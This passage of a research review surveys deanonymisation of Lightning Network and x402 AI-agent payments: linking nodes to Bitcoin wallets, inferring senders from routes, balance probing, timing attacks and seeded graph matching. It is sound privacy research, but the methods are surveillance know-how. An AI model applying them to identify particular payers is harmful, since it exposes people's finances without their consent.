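Kappos and colleagues followed the same trail to 27,183 transactions that appeared to open private channels. They identified both participants in 7.5 percent of these and one participant in 79.3 percent. Keeping a channel out of the public announcements therefore gives limited protection if its owner funds it with change from a public one. They report no check of these identifications against known owners, so the percentages measure how often the method gives an answer rather than its accuracy.

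### Testing the links with real payments

Romiti and colleagues checked some of their links using two Lightning nodes of their own. They opened a channel from the first node to a target node, with a capacity of 100,000 satoshis (a satoshi is a hundred-millionth of a bitcoin), and sent 1,000 satoshis through the target to their second node. This left the target with 1,000 satoshis in the new channel. When the researchers closed the channel, the closing transaction paid that amount to a Bitcoin address the target controlled.

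This worked with 52 nodes, but only 11 of them later spent the coins. The test required this because closing a channel normally sends the coins to a new address, which nothing on the ledger connects to the rest of the owner's wallet. If the owner later spends those coins together with others, co-spending adds the new address to a larger cluster. The researchers' rules had already linked that cluster to the node in 7 of the 11 cases. Three more nodes, which provided incoming channels as a service, opened channels to the researchers and so revealed the clusters they paid from. The rules had linked two of the three to the right cluster.

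The other five results don't refute the links. A node can have many clusters, and this test reveals only one. Coin reuse alone found about four clusters for each node it linked. If a node spent the 1,000 satoshis alone, or together with coins from a channel missing from the dataset, the revealed cluster would match nothing even if all the links were correct. Refuting a link would require evidence that someone else controlled the linked cluster, which the test couldn't provide.

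For the same reason, the test can confirm links but not refute them, so it can't measure how often the rules are wrong, however many nodes it includes. A node also counted as confirmed if just one of its clusters matched, although its other clusters might have belonged to somebody else. The matches are encouraging, but guessing would also have produced some, because each channel has only two ends.

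The sample is also too small to give a precise success rate. With 7 matches out of 11, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 31 to 89 percent, which assumes a random sample. The researchers chose only some targets at random, from nodes they had already linked. They chose others because those nodes had the most channel closings and were likely to reuse their coins, which the rules depend on. They kept the test small to avoid disturbing the network, though each target needed only two Bitcoin transactions and some Lightning fees.

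### The network in 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the study. *What Does It Cost to Force-Close a Lightning Channel?* (Kumar, 2026) names only two papers that used closing transactions to link channels to Bitcoin wallets, Kappos et al. (2020) and Romiti et al. (2020). The percentages in the table therefore describe the network as it was six years ago.

The number of public channels is about the same as it was then. Kumar counted 40,353 open public channels at the end of October 2026, less than half the peak of 90,340 but close to the 37,996 that were open when Romiti and colleagues finished collecting data. The money in them has more than tripled, from about 1,100 bitcoins to about 3,700. The second figure comes from Kumar (2026), in *Does Client Diversity Protect the Lightning Network?*, which found 9,868 nodes with at least one public channel on October 4. (The 10,910 nodes in the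 earlier study are not comparable, because they include every node seen over more than two years.)

Almost 2,000 of the nodes in 2026 belonged to one operator and held a total of 1.4 bitcoins. Kumar recognised them by a prefix in their names and by their channels to the operator's larger nodes. Grouping nodes by name still works on owners who don't try to hide. Kumar warns that smaller groups of nodes with one owner but no shared name would go undetected, so nobody knows how many independent parties the 9,868 nodes represent.

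### Wallet habits and funding

Romiti and colleagues listed several ways for owners to avoid these links. Owners can fund channels from separate wallets, and avoid using the change from one channel to fund the next or collecting all their coins in one place after channels close. In theory, a CoinJoin could hide the party funding a channel among unrelated people. Owners of several nodes can give them dissimilar names and host them with different companies.

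Built-in wallets made most of this inconvenient, because a node normally funded all its channels from one wallet and received the coins back there. By 2020, LND, the most widely used Lightning software, and c-lightning (now Core Lightning) had begun to let owners use an external wallet instead. Romiti and colleagues hoped this would spread funding across more wallets.

It seems to have had little effect on LND users, judging by evidence that Kumar collected for another purpose. LND's built-in wallet constructs Bitcoin transactions in a recognisable way, and Kumar used this to check which software each node ran. Of 3,207 nodes that announced features found only in LND, 99 percent had funded channels in the style of the built-in wallet. That 99 percent could include owners who occasionally used an outside wallet, so it shows only what owners usually do. The coins in a built-in wallet may also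 have come from more than one place.

The ledger still doesn't show which end funded an ordinary channel. Kumar treats the funder as certain only when one transaction opens several channels that share exactly one node. This applies the reasoning behind entity reuse to a single transaction.

Two newer ways of funding channels could make the old rules less reliable. The first is dual funding, in which both parties contribute coins when they open a channel. In 2020 this was only under discussion, but Kumar now lists it among the features that some nodes announce. A dual-funded channel has no single payer to identify. If both parties' coins are inputs to the same transaction, the ordinary co-spending rule would also wrongly assign their wallets to one owner. It is unclear how many channels are opened this way.

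The second is splicing, which lets two parties add or remove coins without closing their channel. It was added to the Lightning specification in March 2026, according to Bitcoin Optech (2026), a newsletter for Bitcoin developers. An owner who can add money to an existing channel has less need to close it and open another, and coin reuse depends on finding that sequence. A splice that adds money can also spend the channel's shared coins alongside one party's private coins, so an analyst who applied co-spending to it would wrongly treat the shared address as that party's own. Kumar found only 59 splices of public channels up to October 2026, too few to have changed the results much.

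### Channels that outsiders can't see

Simple taproot channels are harder to recognise on the blockchain because they use a newer type of Bitcoin address and combine the two parties' signatures into one when both cooperate. In *Announcing LND v0.21-beta*, Khan (2026) declared them ready for general use in June and wrote that one "can look indistinguishable from any other taproot transaction". The test that Kappos and colleagues used in 2020 to recognise private channels would miss them, because it relied on the older address type and two separate signatures.

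If the parties can't close a channel together, one of them can force close it by publishing their latest agreement as a transaction, which has a recognisable format. Kumar used this format to find force closes of channels that were missing from the public list. In the first ten months of 2026, these outnumbered public force closes by 3.4 to one, and 23 percent of them were of Taproot channels, compared with 3 percent in 2025. Nobody knows how many private channels there are, because the ones that close cooperatively look like ordinary payments.

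The linking rules of Romiti and colleagues start from the public channel list, which shows a channel's two nodes together with its funding transaction. Private channels are not on that list, so an analyst who discovers a private taproot channel from its force close has the Bitcoin transactions but no announcement naming the nodes.

Taproot channels have stayed private partly because the current announcement format doesn't support them. Bitcoin Optech's *Channel announcements* explains that an announcement must be signed with the keys to a Bitcoin output of the older type. This requirement prevents anyone from flooding the network with invented channels, because each announcement must be backed by real coins on the blockchain. It also publicly links nodes to a particular output, and all this research depends on that link. A proposed format, version 1.75, would let owners announce taproot channels.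 It would still identify the output, so announcing a taproot channel would give analysts the same kind of link.

*ZK-gossip for lightning channel announcements* (Halseth, 2025) proposed a way to remove that starting point. The two nodes would announce their channel with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it. The proof would show that they jointly control an unspent Bitcoin output at least as large as the announced capacity, without identifying the output. Observers would still see the two nodes but could no longer look up the transaction that funded the channel.

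Other developers liked the idea but doubted that it was ready. One pointed out that the announced capacity could still help an observer search for the matching output, and several suggested making it less precise. Nodes would also no longer be able to tell from the blockchain that a channel had closed, so Halseth proposed that owners renew their announcements about every two weeks. Creating the proof took about 80 seconds on a laptop, but one developer saw a bigger obstacle in the lack of mature proof software that the developers of every Lightning implementation would be willing to adopt. In June 2026, Khan still described even ordinary public taproot channels as a future step.

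## What the channel graph reveals about who pays whom

Knowing who runs a Lightning node doesn't tell an observer whom that node pays. The observer most likely to see a payment is someone running a node that forwards it, but onion routing hides from them whether the node's neighbours on the route are the sender and recipient or other intermediaries.

A payment's anonymity set is the group of nodes that, as far as an observer can tell, could be its sender or recipient. In Lightning this set is often small, despite the network's thousands of nodes, because senders choose their routes predictably.

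### How a predictable route narrows the candidates

Tor picks its relays at random, whereas Lightning software looks for a short, cheap route through a map that everyone can download. Kumble, Epema and Roos (2021), in *How Lightning's Routing Diminishes its Anonymity*, read the code of three Lightning programs to find out how each one chose. LND, which ran about 92 percent of the nodes in their data, gave every channel a cost and took the route with the lowest total:

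cost = fee + (amount × timelock × 15 × 10⁻⁹) + penalty for recent failures

A channel's timelock is the number of Bitcoin blocks it adds to the time a stalled payment can tie up money. For a payment of 100,000 satoshis and a timelock of 144 blocks, or about a day, the middle term is 0.2 satoshis. Fees and timelocks are public, so an observer who can estimate the amount can work out most senders' routes. The other two programs added a little randomness. C-lightning varied the fee by up to 5 percent, and Eclair chose among the three cheapest routes.

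Suppose Michael's node receives a payment from Celia's and passes it to Ruth's. Alice remains a possible sender only if her cheapest route to some recipient runs through Celia, Michael and Ruth in that order. *On the Anonymity of Peer-To-Peer Network Anonymity Schemes Used by Cryptocurrencies* (2022) uses Bayes' theorem to calculate how likely each candidate is. For a pair consisting of one sender and one recipient, the theorem gives:

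P(pair | observation) ∝ P(observation | pair) × P(pair)

If every pair has a single cheapest route, P(observation | pair) is 1 when that route fits what Michael saw and 0 when it doesn't. Kumble and colleagues assumed that all pairs were equally likely at the start, so the pairs that fit remain equally likely and the rest are ruled out. An observer who knew that one candidate was a busy shop could guess better by giving payments to that shop a higher starting probability.

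Michael can also get a clue from the deadlines. Each node on a route promises to pay the next one if it produces a secret number in time. The recipient holds the secret and releases it once the promises reach them. Deadlines get shorter towards the recipient, by the timelock that each channel publishes, so Michael can see how much time is left for the rest of the route. If the channels beyond Ruth have 40 blocks in total, and she has one channel with a timelock of 40 and several with 144, the recipient must be at the other end of the 40-block channel.

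### What 21 forwarding nodes could work out

Kumble and colleagues tested this by simulating 1,000 payments of up to 100,000 satoshis between random nodes. They used the channel graph of June 2020, which had 4,791 active nodes and 28,997 channels. Their observer controlled 21 nodes, of which six were the best connected in the network, five were poorly connected and ten were random. These nodes forwarded payments honestly and analysed only what passed through them.

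Just over half the payments passed through at least one of the 21 nodes. Each time one of these nodes observed a payment, it could narrow the recipient to a single candidate in 50 percent of cases and the sender in 28 percent. It identified at least one of them in 70 percent of cases and both in 8 percent. The results barely changed when the observer didn't know which program each node ran.

These percentages are shares of observations, and some payments passed through several of the observer's nodes and so were observed more than once. The nodes made about 61 observations per 100 payments. Nodes working separately therefore identified one end of at most 42 payments in 100, and both ends of at most five.

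An observer who combined records from several nodes did better. All the promises along a route contain the same hash, a fingerprint of the secret number, so the observer could recognise a payment that had passed through more than one of these nodes. For such payments, the observer always narrowed the recipient to one candidate, and did the same for the sender 40 to 50 percent of the time.

Well-connected nodes can observe more payments, but they also have more possible senders and recipients to consider for each one. They are also expensive, as the ten largest had an average capacity of about 54 bitcoins, compared with 0.115 across all nodes.

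The simulated senders followed the same rules the observer used to predict them, so the results show how distinctive the routes were, which is only part of what an observer of real payments would need. Kumble and colleagues also assumed that senders give up after one failed attempt, because a stalled payment can take more than six hours to time out. In practice, senders usually get an error message and try again. Pickhardt, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Security and Privacy of Lightning Network Payments with Uncertain Channel Balances* that each attempt takes a few seconds. A payment that succeeds on its third attempt may not have taken the route the observer expects.

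Many users are also missing from the channel graph. Wallets with unannounced channels connect through their providers' nodes, as Kumar notes, so for these users the calculation could at best identify the provider. Observers now also have to predict how a fourth program, LDK, finds routes. Bitcoin Optech (2025) reported on research that compared its route-finding with that of Core Lightning (formerly c-lightning), Eclair and LND.

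### Guessing the sender

Kappos and colleagues traced private channels through real Bitcoin transactions, but this is their only privacy result from the live network. They measured channel balances on Bitcoin's test network, where coins are worthless, and all their results about payments come from simulations.

Their observer always guesses that the neighbour who handed over the payment is the sender. If a route has *n* intermediaries and the observer is equally likely to be any of them, the guess is right with probability 1/*n*. It is certain to be right when there is only one intermediary, and this alone gave a success rate of 15 percent in a simulation with random senders and small payments. With well-connected senders and large payments the routes were shorter, and the rate rose to 57 percent. (Both figures use the lengths of all routes. A given node is more likely to be on a long route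 than a short one, so its own guesses would probably do worse.)

Even if an intermediary correctly guesses who sent a payment, the sender can claim to have forwarded it for somebody else, because the intermediary doesn't know its own position on the route. Béres, Seres and Benczúr (2019) call this plausible deniability in *A Cryptoeconomic Traffic Analysis of Bitcoin's Lightning Network*.

Failed payments can help an observer identify the sender. If the observer forwards a payment and it fails further along the route, the next node was not the recipient. On a route with two intermediaries, the observer must then be the first, so the node before it is the sender. In the simulation with short routes, the success rate for failed payments reached 83 percent.

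### Balances and timing

Only a channel's two owners should know how they divide its capacity, but two teams showed that an outsider with a few channels can often find out by sending test payments and studying the responses. Kappos and colleagues found the balances of 568 of the 1,017 channels they tried. Tikhomirov, Pickhardt and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Channel Balances in the Lightning Network*, found the full balances of more than 1,000 of 1,628 channels, spending at most a minute on each. Both teams probed only the test network, partly for ethical reasons, and the second could not reach unannounced channels. Pickhardt and colleagues add that ordinary payments leak the same information, since the sender learns from each failed attempt which channel lacked funds.

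Every payment changes channel balances, so an observer who tracks them doesn't need a node on the route to detect payments. Kappos and colleagues simulated an observer who compares two snapshots of the whole network and looks for connected channels whose balances changed by matching amounts. With snapshots 30 seconds apart, the observer found 67 percent of payments, and about 95 percent of the reported payments were real.

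However, the simulation made the observer's task easier than it would be in practice. It had 2,000 payments a day, or one every 43 seconds, so few overlapped. It also assumed that the observer could measure almost every balance within 30 seconds, which is about how long a single channel took in practice. The test by Tikhomirov and colleagues ran for 14 hours. Kappos and colleagues estimated that covering 4,811 live channels would cost about 1.1 bitcoins and tie up another 110. Their result is good evidence that known balances would expose payments, but it does little to show that anyone could follow live payments this way.

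Timing can also reveal a payment's sender and recipient, because messages take longer to travel further. In *Counting Down Thunder*, Rohrer and Tschorsch (2020) showed on an isolated part of the test network that a node can measure these timings, then simulated the attack on a larger scale. In the simulation, over half of the identifications made by an observer with more than ten nodes were correct. The observer found up to half of the senders and recipients, depending heavily on where its nodes were. Kumble and colleagues thought that recipients could counter a similar timing method by adding random delays of less than a second.

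### What a few large operators could see

In Rohrer and Tschorsch's simulations, the most central node saw close to 50 percent of payments and the top four saw 72 percent. Kumble and colleagues found that 21 nodes, including the six best connected, saw only a little over half. The shares differ, but in both studies a few nodes saw a large part of the traffic.

These figures count nodes, and one operator may run many. Romiti and colleagues calculated the cheapest route between every pair of nodes for a range of amounts, then used their clusters of nodes to identify the operators on each route. One operator was on almost 40 percent of the routes. Five operators together were on up to 60 percent and could learn the amounts, because every intermediary sees roughly how much it forwards.

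Learning who pays whom is harder. Romiti and colleagues counted routes on which the same operator owned both the first and last intermediaries. Such an operator can recognise the payment at both nodes by its hash, and so knows that the node before the first intermediary is the sender and the node after the last is the recipient. Such routes made up 5 to 16 percent of the total, with the highest share for large payments, which only a few channels can carry. The main text attributes the 16 percent to five operators, but the appendix says one would be enough.

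These are shares of possible routes, and nobody knows how many payments travelled along them. The messages also don't show an operator that its nodes were the first and last on the route, so it would have to work that out. The candidate-narrowing method of Kumble and colleagues might make this possible for some payments.

The network still depended on large nodes in 2026. Kumar modelled node failures and found that losing one node run by the company ACINQ would disconnect four times as much of the remaining network as losing all 619 Core Lightning nodes that could forward payments. A node that so many routes depend on is also well placed to observe payments, though Kumar measured connections rather than payments.

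### Public data and taking part

The methods differ in what they require of an observer.

| Finding | What the observer needs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Private channels (Kappos and colleagues) | Public data only | Live network |
| Operators' share of routes (Romiti and colleagues) | Public data to calculate it, the operators' own nodes to exploit it | Calculated from the live graph |
| Senders and recipients from routes (Kumble and colleagues) | A node that forwards the payment | Simulation |
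| Senders by guessing (Kappos and colleagues) | A node that forwards the payment | Simulation |
| Senders and recipients from timing (Rohrer and Tschorsch) | Forwarding nodes and measured delays | Mostly simulation |
| Channel balances (Kappos and colleagues; Tikhomirov and colleagues) | Channels from which to send test payments | Test network |
| Payments from balances (Kappos and colleagues) | Repeated measurements of most balances | Simulation |

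An analyst can use Bitcoin's public ledger to link addresses years after the payments were made. Identifying the sender and recipient of a Lightning payment requires someone to have observed it as it happened, as an x402 facilitator does with the payments it submits. An investigator who starts later would need records from a node on the route.

Nodes often keep such records. LND stores the amount, time and channels of each payment a node forwards. In June 2026, Khan announced a command for deleting old entries, so that a break-in to the node exposes less data.

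### Defences and their use in 2026

Senders could choose longer routes, which make it less likely that an intermediary's neighbour on the route is the sender or recipient, but also let more intermediaries see the amount. Béres, Seres and Benczúr found that routes of up to six steps raised the median cost only slightly.

Senders can also make the recipient seem further away by adding spare time to the deadlines, which is called shadow routing. Kumble and colleagues tried it on 100 simulated payments and found that it greatly enlarged the set of possible recipients but left the set of possible senders about the same. The extra time also lets a stalled payment tie up other people's money for longer, which helps anyone trying to disrupt the network.

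Another proposal, anonymous multi-hop locks, would replace the shared hash with a different value at each step. Someone who owned two nodes could then no longer match a payment by its hash, but could still compare amounts and times. Kappos and colleagues thought this would be easy while traffic was light. Lightning had not adopted the proposal when Kumble and colleagues wrote in 2021.

Pickhardt and colleagues report that the three main programs of the time had all adopted multi-part payments, in which the sender splits a payment and can send the parts along different routes. An intermediary that carries one part doesn't see the full amount. Smaller parts can also use more channels, which may help because Romiti and colleagues found that large payments were the most exposed. But all the parts share one hash, and using more routes gives an observer more chances to see a part. Pickhardt and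 colleagues did not measure the net effect on anonymity.

Some defences are aimed at outsiders who watch internet traffic. Paech announced in *Core Lightning 26.04* that the program now makes all its messages to other nodes the same length, except those to Eclair and older versions of LND. The change doesn't affect what a node on the route can see.

Blinded paths hide the recipient's node from the payer. An ordinary invoice names that node, which the payer may be able to link to Bitcoin addresses. With a blinded path, the recipient encrypts the last part of the route, and the payer sees only the node where that part begins. Spark's *Blinded Paths in Lightning*, a vendor's guide, notes that this introduction node and the amount remain visible. Bitcoin Optech (2026) reported in January that LDK had added dummy hops, extra steps that make it harder to tell how far away the recipient is.

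Offers are reusable payment codes that can use blinded paths, so a shop can display a permanent code without revealing its node. They became part of the Lightning specification in September 2024 as BOLT 12. Spark's *BOLT12 Adoption in 2026* reports that three of the four main Lightning programs supported them by mid-2026. The exception was LND. According to Kumar, 84 percent of public nodes ran LND in October, and those nodes held 84 percent of capacity.

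LND users have some of this protection. Lightning Labs' *Announcing LND v0.20-beta* (2025) lists better control over incoming funds for invoices with blinded paths, so LND users can use blinded paths without waiting for offers. Version 0.21 added support for relaying onion messages, the private messages that offers rely on, though by default a node relays them only for peers it shares a channel with. Khan described offers as a future upgrade.

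Blinded paths hide the sender much less well than the recipient. The sender's software still has to find a route to the introduction node through the public graph, and the nodes along that route can compare it with the cheapest routes from possible senders.

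## Recognising a participant by its pattern of contacts

The inferences so far depend on details of how Bitcoin and Lightning work, such as who signs a transaction's inputs and how software chooses a route. A more general approach needs only a record of who dealt with whom. Suppose a telephone company replaces every name in its records with a random number. One customer still has 14 contacts, three of whom also call one another, and perhaps no other customer has the same pattern. Someone who knows this pattern can find that customer's number and see everything else recorded under it.

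In *Privacy and Uniqueness of Neighborhoods in Social Networks*, Romanini, Lehmann and Kivelä (2020) find that how often such patterns are unique depends mostly on how many contacts people have. They define a person's neighbourhood as the person's contacts and the links among them, and call it unique if nobody else's has the same shape. As a rule of thumb, they regard the privacy risk as high when people have more than 10 contacts on average. Outside a narrow range of average contact numbers, either nearly all neighbourhoods are unique or nearly none are.

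A unique neighbourhood identifies a participant only to an observer who knows that neighbourhood accurately. De Jong, van der Loo and Takes (2026), in *Fuzzy k-anonymity in complex networks*, described each member of 39 real networks by the number of contacts it had and the number of pairs of those contacts that were linked to each other. When they allowed both numbers to be off by 5 percent, an average of 64 percent of previously unique members matched at least one other member. An error of 10 percent raised this to 82 percent.

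This protection is weaker than it sounds, because an observer facing a single lookalike still has an even chance of guessing right. For people with fewer than 20 contacts, 5 percent is less than one contact, so a lookalike must have exactly the same number of contacts and can differ only in how many pairs of them are linked. De Jong and colleagues also tested only immediate neighbourhoods, whereas an observer may have a whole second network to compare.

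### Matching Flickr accounts to Twitter accounts

In *De-anonymizing Social Networks*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2009) showed that a second network can help identify people in an anonymised one. They collected the public connections of 3.3 million accounts on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and 224,000 accounts on Twitter. They then removed the names from the Twitter data and tried to work out which Twitter account belonged to each Flickr user.

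Their program starts from a few known matches, called seeds. Suppose three Flickr users have already been matched to their Twitter accounts, and a fourth Flickr user is connected to all three. The program scores every unmatched Twitter account by how many of the three it is connected to, and adjusts for popular accounts, which are connected to many others anyway. It accepts the best candidate only if that candidate scores well above the second best, and only if the same search run from Twitter to Flickr gives the same pair. Each new match then helps to find others. The program also rechecks its early matches, which are the least reliable.

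With too few seeds, this process dies out. In a separate test on two overlapping parts of a social network, each with over 100,000 members, it usually either stopped after finding a few dozen people or identified a large share of the members. The shift to the larger result came somewhere between 15 and 45 seeds, though the researchers warn that this number depends heavily on the network.

The check on the Flickr and Twitter matches used about 27,000 pairs of accounts with matching usernames or names. Of these, 150 were seeds, chosen at random from the pairs whose Flickr account had at least 80 connections. The program matched 30.8 percent of the pairs correctly and 12.1 percent wrongly, and left 57 percent unmatched. It achieved this even though less than 15 percent of these people's connections appeared on both sites.

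The 12 percent error rate in the paper's abstract is a share of everyone tested. Of the matches the program made, about 28 percent were wrong. The percentages also give more weight to people with more connections, so the unweighted share of people identified was probably lower.

The real error rate may have been even higher, because the test covered only people known to have accounts on both sites. The researchers estimated that fewer than a quarter of Twitter users were also on Flickr. Any match for the rest would be wrong, but the test didn't count those errors.

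Many of the wrong answers were close. In 41 percent of them the program picked a direct contact of the right person, and in 55 percent it picked someone who reported the same country or US state. Such an answer may be good enough for an advertiser, but an investigator who relied on it would accuse the wrong person.

### Recognising people by their phone calls

A participant who suspects somebody is watching can adopt a new pseudonym. Creţu, Monti and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time*, tested whether people remain recognisable when they and their contacts all change pseudonyms. The researchers used 35 weeks of call and text records from 43,606 subscribers of a mobile phone company.

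They trained a neural network on the first 15 weeks to turn each subscriber's week of records into a list of numbers, with similar lists for different weeks of the same person. They then took a later week of a known person's records and looked for the subscriber in the earlier data with the most similar list. The network linked the two periods without pseudonyms, using who was in contact with whom and habits such as how often people called and how long they waited between calls.

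The table shows how often it found the right person when the two weeks were one week apart.

| What the observer has | Right person ranked first | In the top 10 | In the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own calls and texts | 14.7% | 34.7% | 61.9% |
| Also those of the person's contacts | 52.4% | 77.2% | 92.4% |
| Also those of the contacts' contacts | 56.7% | 81.7% | 94.6% |

A random guess would be right once in 43,606 tries. After 20 weeks, the network could still identify 24.3 percent of people from their own records and those of their contacts. It did worse in weeks with a national holiday, which suggests that it had learned people's weekly routines. Its accuracy rose to 66 percent when it had 16 weeks of records about the target instead of one. People with more calls and texts were easier to recognise.

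Most of the improvement in the table comes from seeing the contacts' records. Only a phone company or a government agency is likely to have such records for telephone calls, but on a public payment ledger anyone can look up whom a wallet's contacts have paid.

Creţu and colleagues repeated the test with Bluetooth records showing which of 587 students had been near one another over four weeks. The network picked the right student 26.4 percent of the time from the student's direct contacts alone.

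The contribution of the contact graph's shape is less clear. The researchers also ran a method from 2014 that uses only the number of contacts each of a person's contacts has. It identified 0.3 percent of subscribers from the same records in which the network identified 52.4 percent. Adding calling habits raised the older method's result to 8.3 percent. That method is cruder in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of structure. But these neighbourhoods averaged only 17 people, and their shape alone seems to have revealed little.

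The 52.4 percent also applies only if the person is in the data. The network always picks the most similar subscriber, even if the real target uses another phone company. An investigator could require a minimum similarity, and in one test such a threshold accepted 99 percent of true pairs and 5 percent of false ones. At that 5 percent rate, comparing one target with 43,605 other subscribers would produce about 2,180 false matches.

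### How much information a match needs

Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve a list of equally likely candidates, so singling out one of *n* takes log₂(*n*) bits of information. That is about 15 bits for the phone subscribers and 20 bits for a million people. Graph structure can provide this information only if participants' neighbourhoods differ from one another and a participant's neighbourhood is similar in both graphs.

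Shirani, Garg and Erkip (2017), in *Seeded Graph Matching*, express both conditions in one formula for random graphs in which every pair of participants is equally likely to be linked:

seeds needed ≈ log₂(*n*) / *I*

A participant is either linked to a given seed or not. The mutual information *I* measures how many bits knowing this in one graph reveals about the same link in the other. It is highest, at one bit per seed, when the two graphs are identical and half of all pairs are linked. In that case, 20 seeds would be enough for a million participants.

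Real networks are much sparser, so few pairs of participants are linked, and checking whether a given pair is linked reveals little. If only one pair in a thousand is linked, *I* falls to about 0.011 bits even when the graphs are identical, and the formula gives about 1,750 seeds. If only half of each participant's links also appear in the other graph, it gives about 4,700. If the two graphs are unrelated, *I* is zero and no number of seeds is enough.

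Narayanan and Shmatikov succeeded with 150 seeds partly because their program reused its own matches as further seeds. Real networks are also uneven, with a few participants who have very many contacts. Chiasserini, Garetto and Leonardi (2014), in *De-anonymizing scale-free social networks by percolation graph matching*, proved that this unevenness helps the observer a great deal. In their model, the number of randomly chosen seeds needed to match most participants grows only slightly faster than the square root of *n*. An observer who can choose seeds by their number of contacts needs far fewer.

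The method matches a participant only when a minimum number of their contacts are already matched, so it can never identify anyone with fewer contacts than that minimum.

Recent theory shows that an observer may not need seeds. *Near-Quadratic Error-Free Graph Matching above Otter's Threshold* (Cheng, Wang and Ying, 2026) gives an algorithm for matching two random graphs that are both incomplete copies of the same original. The algorithm compares the branching pattern of contacts, contacts' contacts and so on around each participant. It matches two participants only if it can pair five contacts of one with five contacts of the other whose own patterns also appear related. In very large graphs, it almost certainly matches nearly everyone and makes no mistakes if more than about 58 percent of a participant's contacts in one graph also appear in the other.

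Earlier algorithms could do this too, but some had running times that grew rapidly as the overlap approached 58 percent, some allowed wrong matches, and others worked only on sparser or nearly identical graphs. The new algorithm's running time grows only a little faster than the square of the number of participants. Cheng and colleagues cite evidence that, below the threshold, no efficient algorithm can correctly match even a fixed share of participants in sparse graphs without seeds. The overlap between Flickr and Twitter was far below the threshold, which fits with the need for seeds there, although social networks are not random graphs of this kind.

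Matching every participant is harder. It requires participants to have, on average, more than about ln(*n*) contacts that appear in both graphs, which is about 14 for a million participants. With fewer, some participants are likely to have no such contacts, so the graphs can't be used to link their two pseudonyms.

### Ten payers and one hub

Suppose ten wallets each pay the same service once and do nothing else. The payment graph is a star with the service at its centre. The service is easy to recognise because it has ten contacts and each payer has only one. The payers are indistinguishable from one another because swapping any two of them leaves the graph unchanged.

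Suppose all ten payers switch to new addresses and each pays the hub again. An observer who recognises the hub can tell that the ten new addresses might belong to the ten old payers. But there are 3,628,800 ways to pair the old addresses with the new ones, and all of them fit the graph equally well. Identifying one payer among ten takes 3.3 bits of information, and the graph's structure provides none. An observer who picked a pairing at random would match one payer correctly on average.

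Seeds barely help. Learning one payer's new address eliminates one candidate, but the other nine payers remain just as hard to tell apart. This is an extreme case of what Narayanan and Shmatikov noted about social networks, where accounts with no connections are impossible to match and accounts with only one are nearly as hard.

The star also doesn't show who controls the payers. They share a counterparty, but they could be ten unrelated customers or ten wallets of one operator, and the graph would be the same in both cases.

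But if three of the ten also pay a second service in both periods, the observer can separate those three from the other seven. If only one does, that payer is unique and the observer can link its old address to its new one. Amounts and times could also separate the payers, as calling habits did for the phone subscribers, but they aren't part of the pattern of contacts.

A smaller graph therefore leaves fewer candidates, which makes each participant easier to single out, but it may also contain less structure to tell them apart. Having fewer candidates helps only modestly, because reducing a million participants to a thousand only halves the information needed, from 20 bits to 10. Losing structure can matter more, as in the star example with only ten candidates.

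The two tests by Creţu and colleagues fit this. There were 74 times as many phone subscribers as students, yet the success rate from direct contacts was less than twice as high for the students. The two kinds of record also differ in other ways, so size is not the only possible explanation. For AI agents, the number of wallets therefore matters less than whether each wallet pays a distinctive mix of services or, like the ten payers, a single service that many others also use.

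## The size, visibility and shape of the agent payment graph

Measurements from 2026 only partly support the idea that AI agents are easier to recognise than Bitcoin users. The x402 graph is much smaller than Bitcoin's, and x402 usually records each purchase in public, but most x402 wallets have too few contacts to stand out. Agents that pay in other ways leave little or no public record.

### Counting x402 wallets

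The largest count covers 280 days on Base, from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. Ling and colleagues found 136.7 million settlements from 491,587 paying addresses to 116,781 receiving addresses. The settlements were worth $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each. On Solana they counted another 49.5 million settlements, from 227,133 payers to 23,743 recipients.

These figures depend on the method used to identify x402 payments. Xiong and colleagues point out that, on the blockchain, a settlement looks the same as any other USDC transfer made with a signed authorisation. Ling and colleagues therefore counted only transfers submitted by one of 30 known facilitators. Dropping that condition would have added just 3.6 million transfers but raised the total value to $772 million, because a small number of authorised transfers are very large. The number of settlements is therefore much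 more certain than their value. Solana has no equivalent record of an authorisation, so the count there includes every USDC transfer whose fee a known facilitator paid, and is an upper bound.

In 2020, Romiti and colleagues worked with 703 million Bitcoin addresses and 10,910 Lightning nodes. The Base graph has far fewer participants than there were Bitcoin addresses and about 50 times as many as there were Lightning nodes, but the three numbers measure different things, and none is a count of people, companies or agents. A Bitcoin wallet can use a new address for every payment, and the 703 million had built up over more than a decade. A Lightning node may serve thousands of people through a phone app. An x402 payer's address is more like an account, but one operator can have hundreds of them. Several agents can also share one wallet, as Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) note in *Anduin*.

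Far fewer wallets are active at any one time. Ling and colleagues counted 175,234 payers on Base in October 2025 but only 14,581 in January 2026, not much more than the number of Lightning nodes. Ramji and colleagues' later data cover 16 blockchains from March to August 2026 and include 162,882 buyers and 50,390 providers. The median payment was one cent.

A few addresses account for most of the activity. On Base, three recipients received more than half of all settlements, and 112 payers made more than half. On Solana, one recipient received 64.5 percent. There are also far fewer working shops than recipients. In June 2026 Coinbase's catalogue advertised 25,163 paid resources on Base, but the payments for all of them went to 811 addresses, and only 249 of those had ever received $10 or more. When Ling and colleagues contacted the 910 web hosts behind the listings, 474 replied with a request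 for payment.

### Stars around a few hubs

Ling and colleagues built a graph of the Base settlements with 536,690 addresses and 718,668 links. Each link joins a payer to a recipient, no matter how many times that payer has paid that recipient. An address has about 2.7 contacts on average, compared with about 12 channels per node in the Lightning graph that Kumble, Epema and Roos used in 2020.

The researchers used label propagation to find groups in the graph. Every address starts with its own label and repeatedly switches to the most common label among its neighbours, and neighbours it has more settlements with count for more. The resulting groups were stars, each with a hub that receives payments from many wallets. The 20 largest stars contained 93 percent of all settlements.

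Ling and colleagues then compared the graph with what one would expect of a marketplace where agents hire one another. In such a market, money would flow both ways, but reciprocity on Base was 0.025, which in so sparse a graph means that about one link in 40 had a return link. Sellers would also share customers. For each pair among the 40 busiest hubs, the researchers divided the number of payers the two hubs shared by the number who had paid at least one of them. The average was 0.0036, so two hubs with 1,000 payers each would have about seven in common, and most pairs had none. The busiest hubs did not trade among themselves either. The most densely connected part of the graph had only 94 addresses, and none of them was a high-volume hub.

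Some low-volume payers have used more than one hub. They link stars together, so about 76 percent of the addresses belong to one connected piece of the graph.

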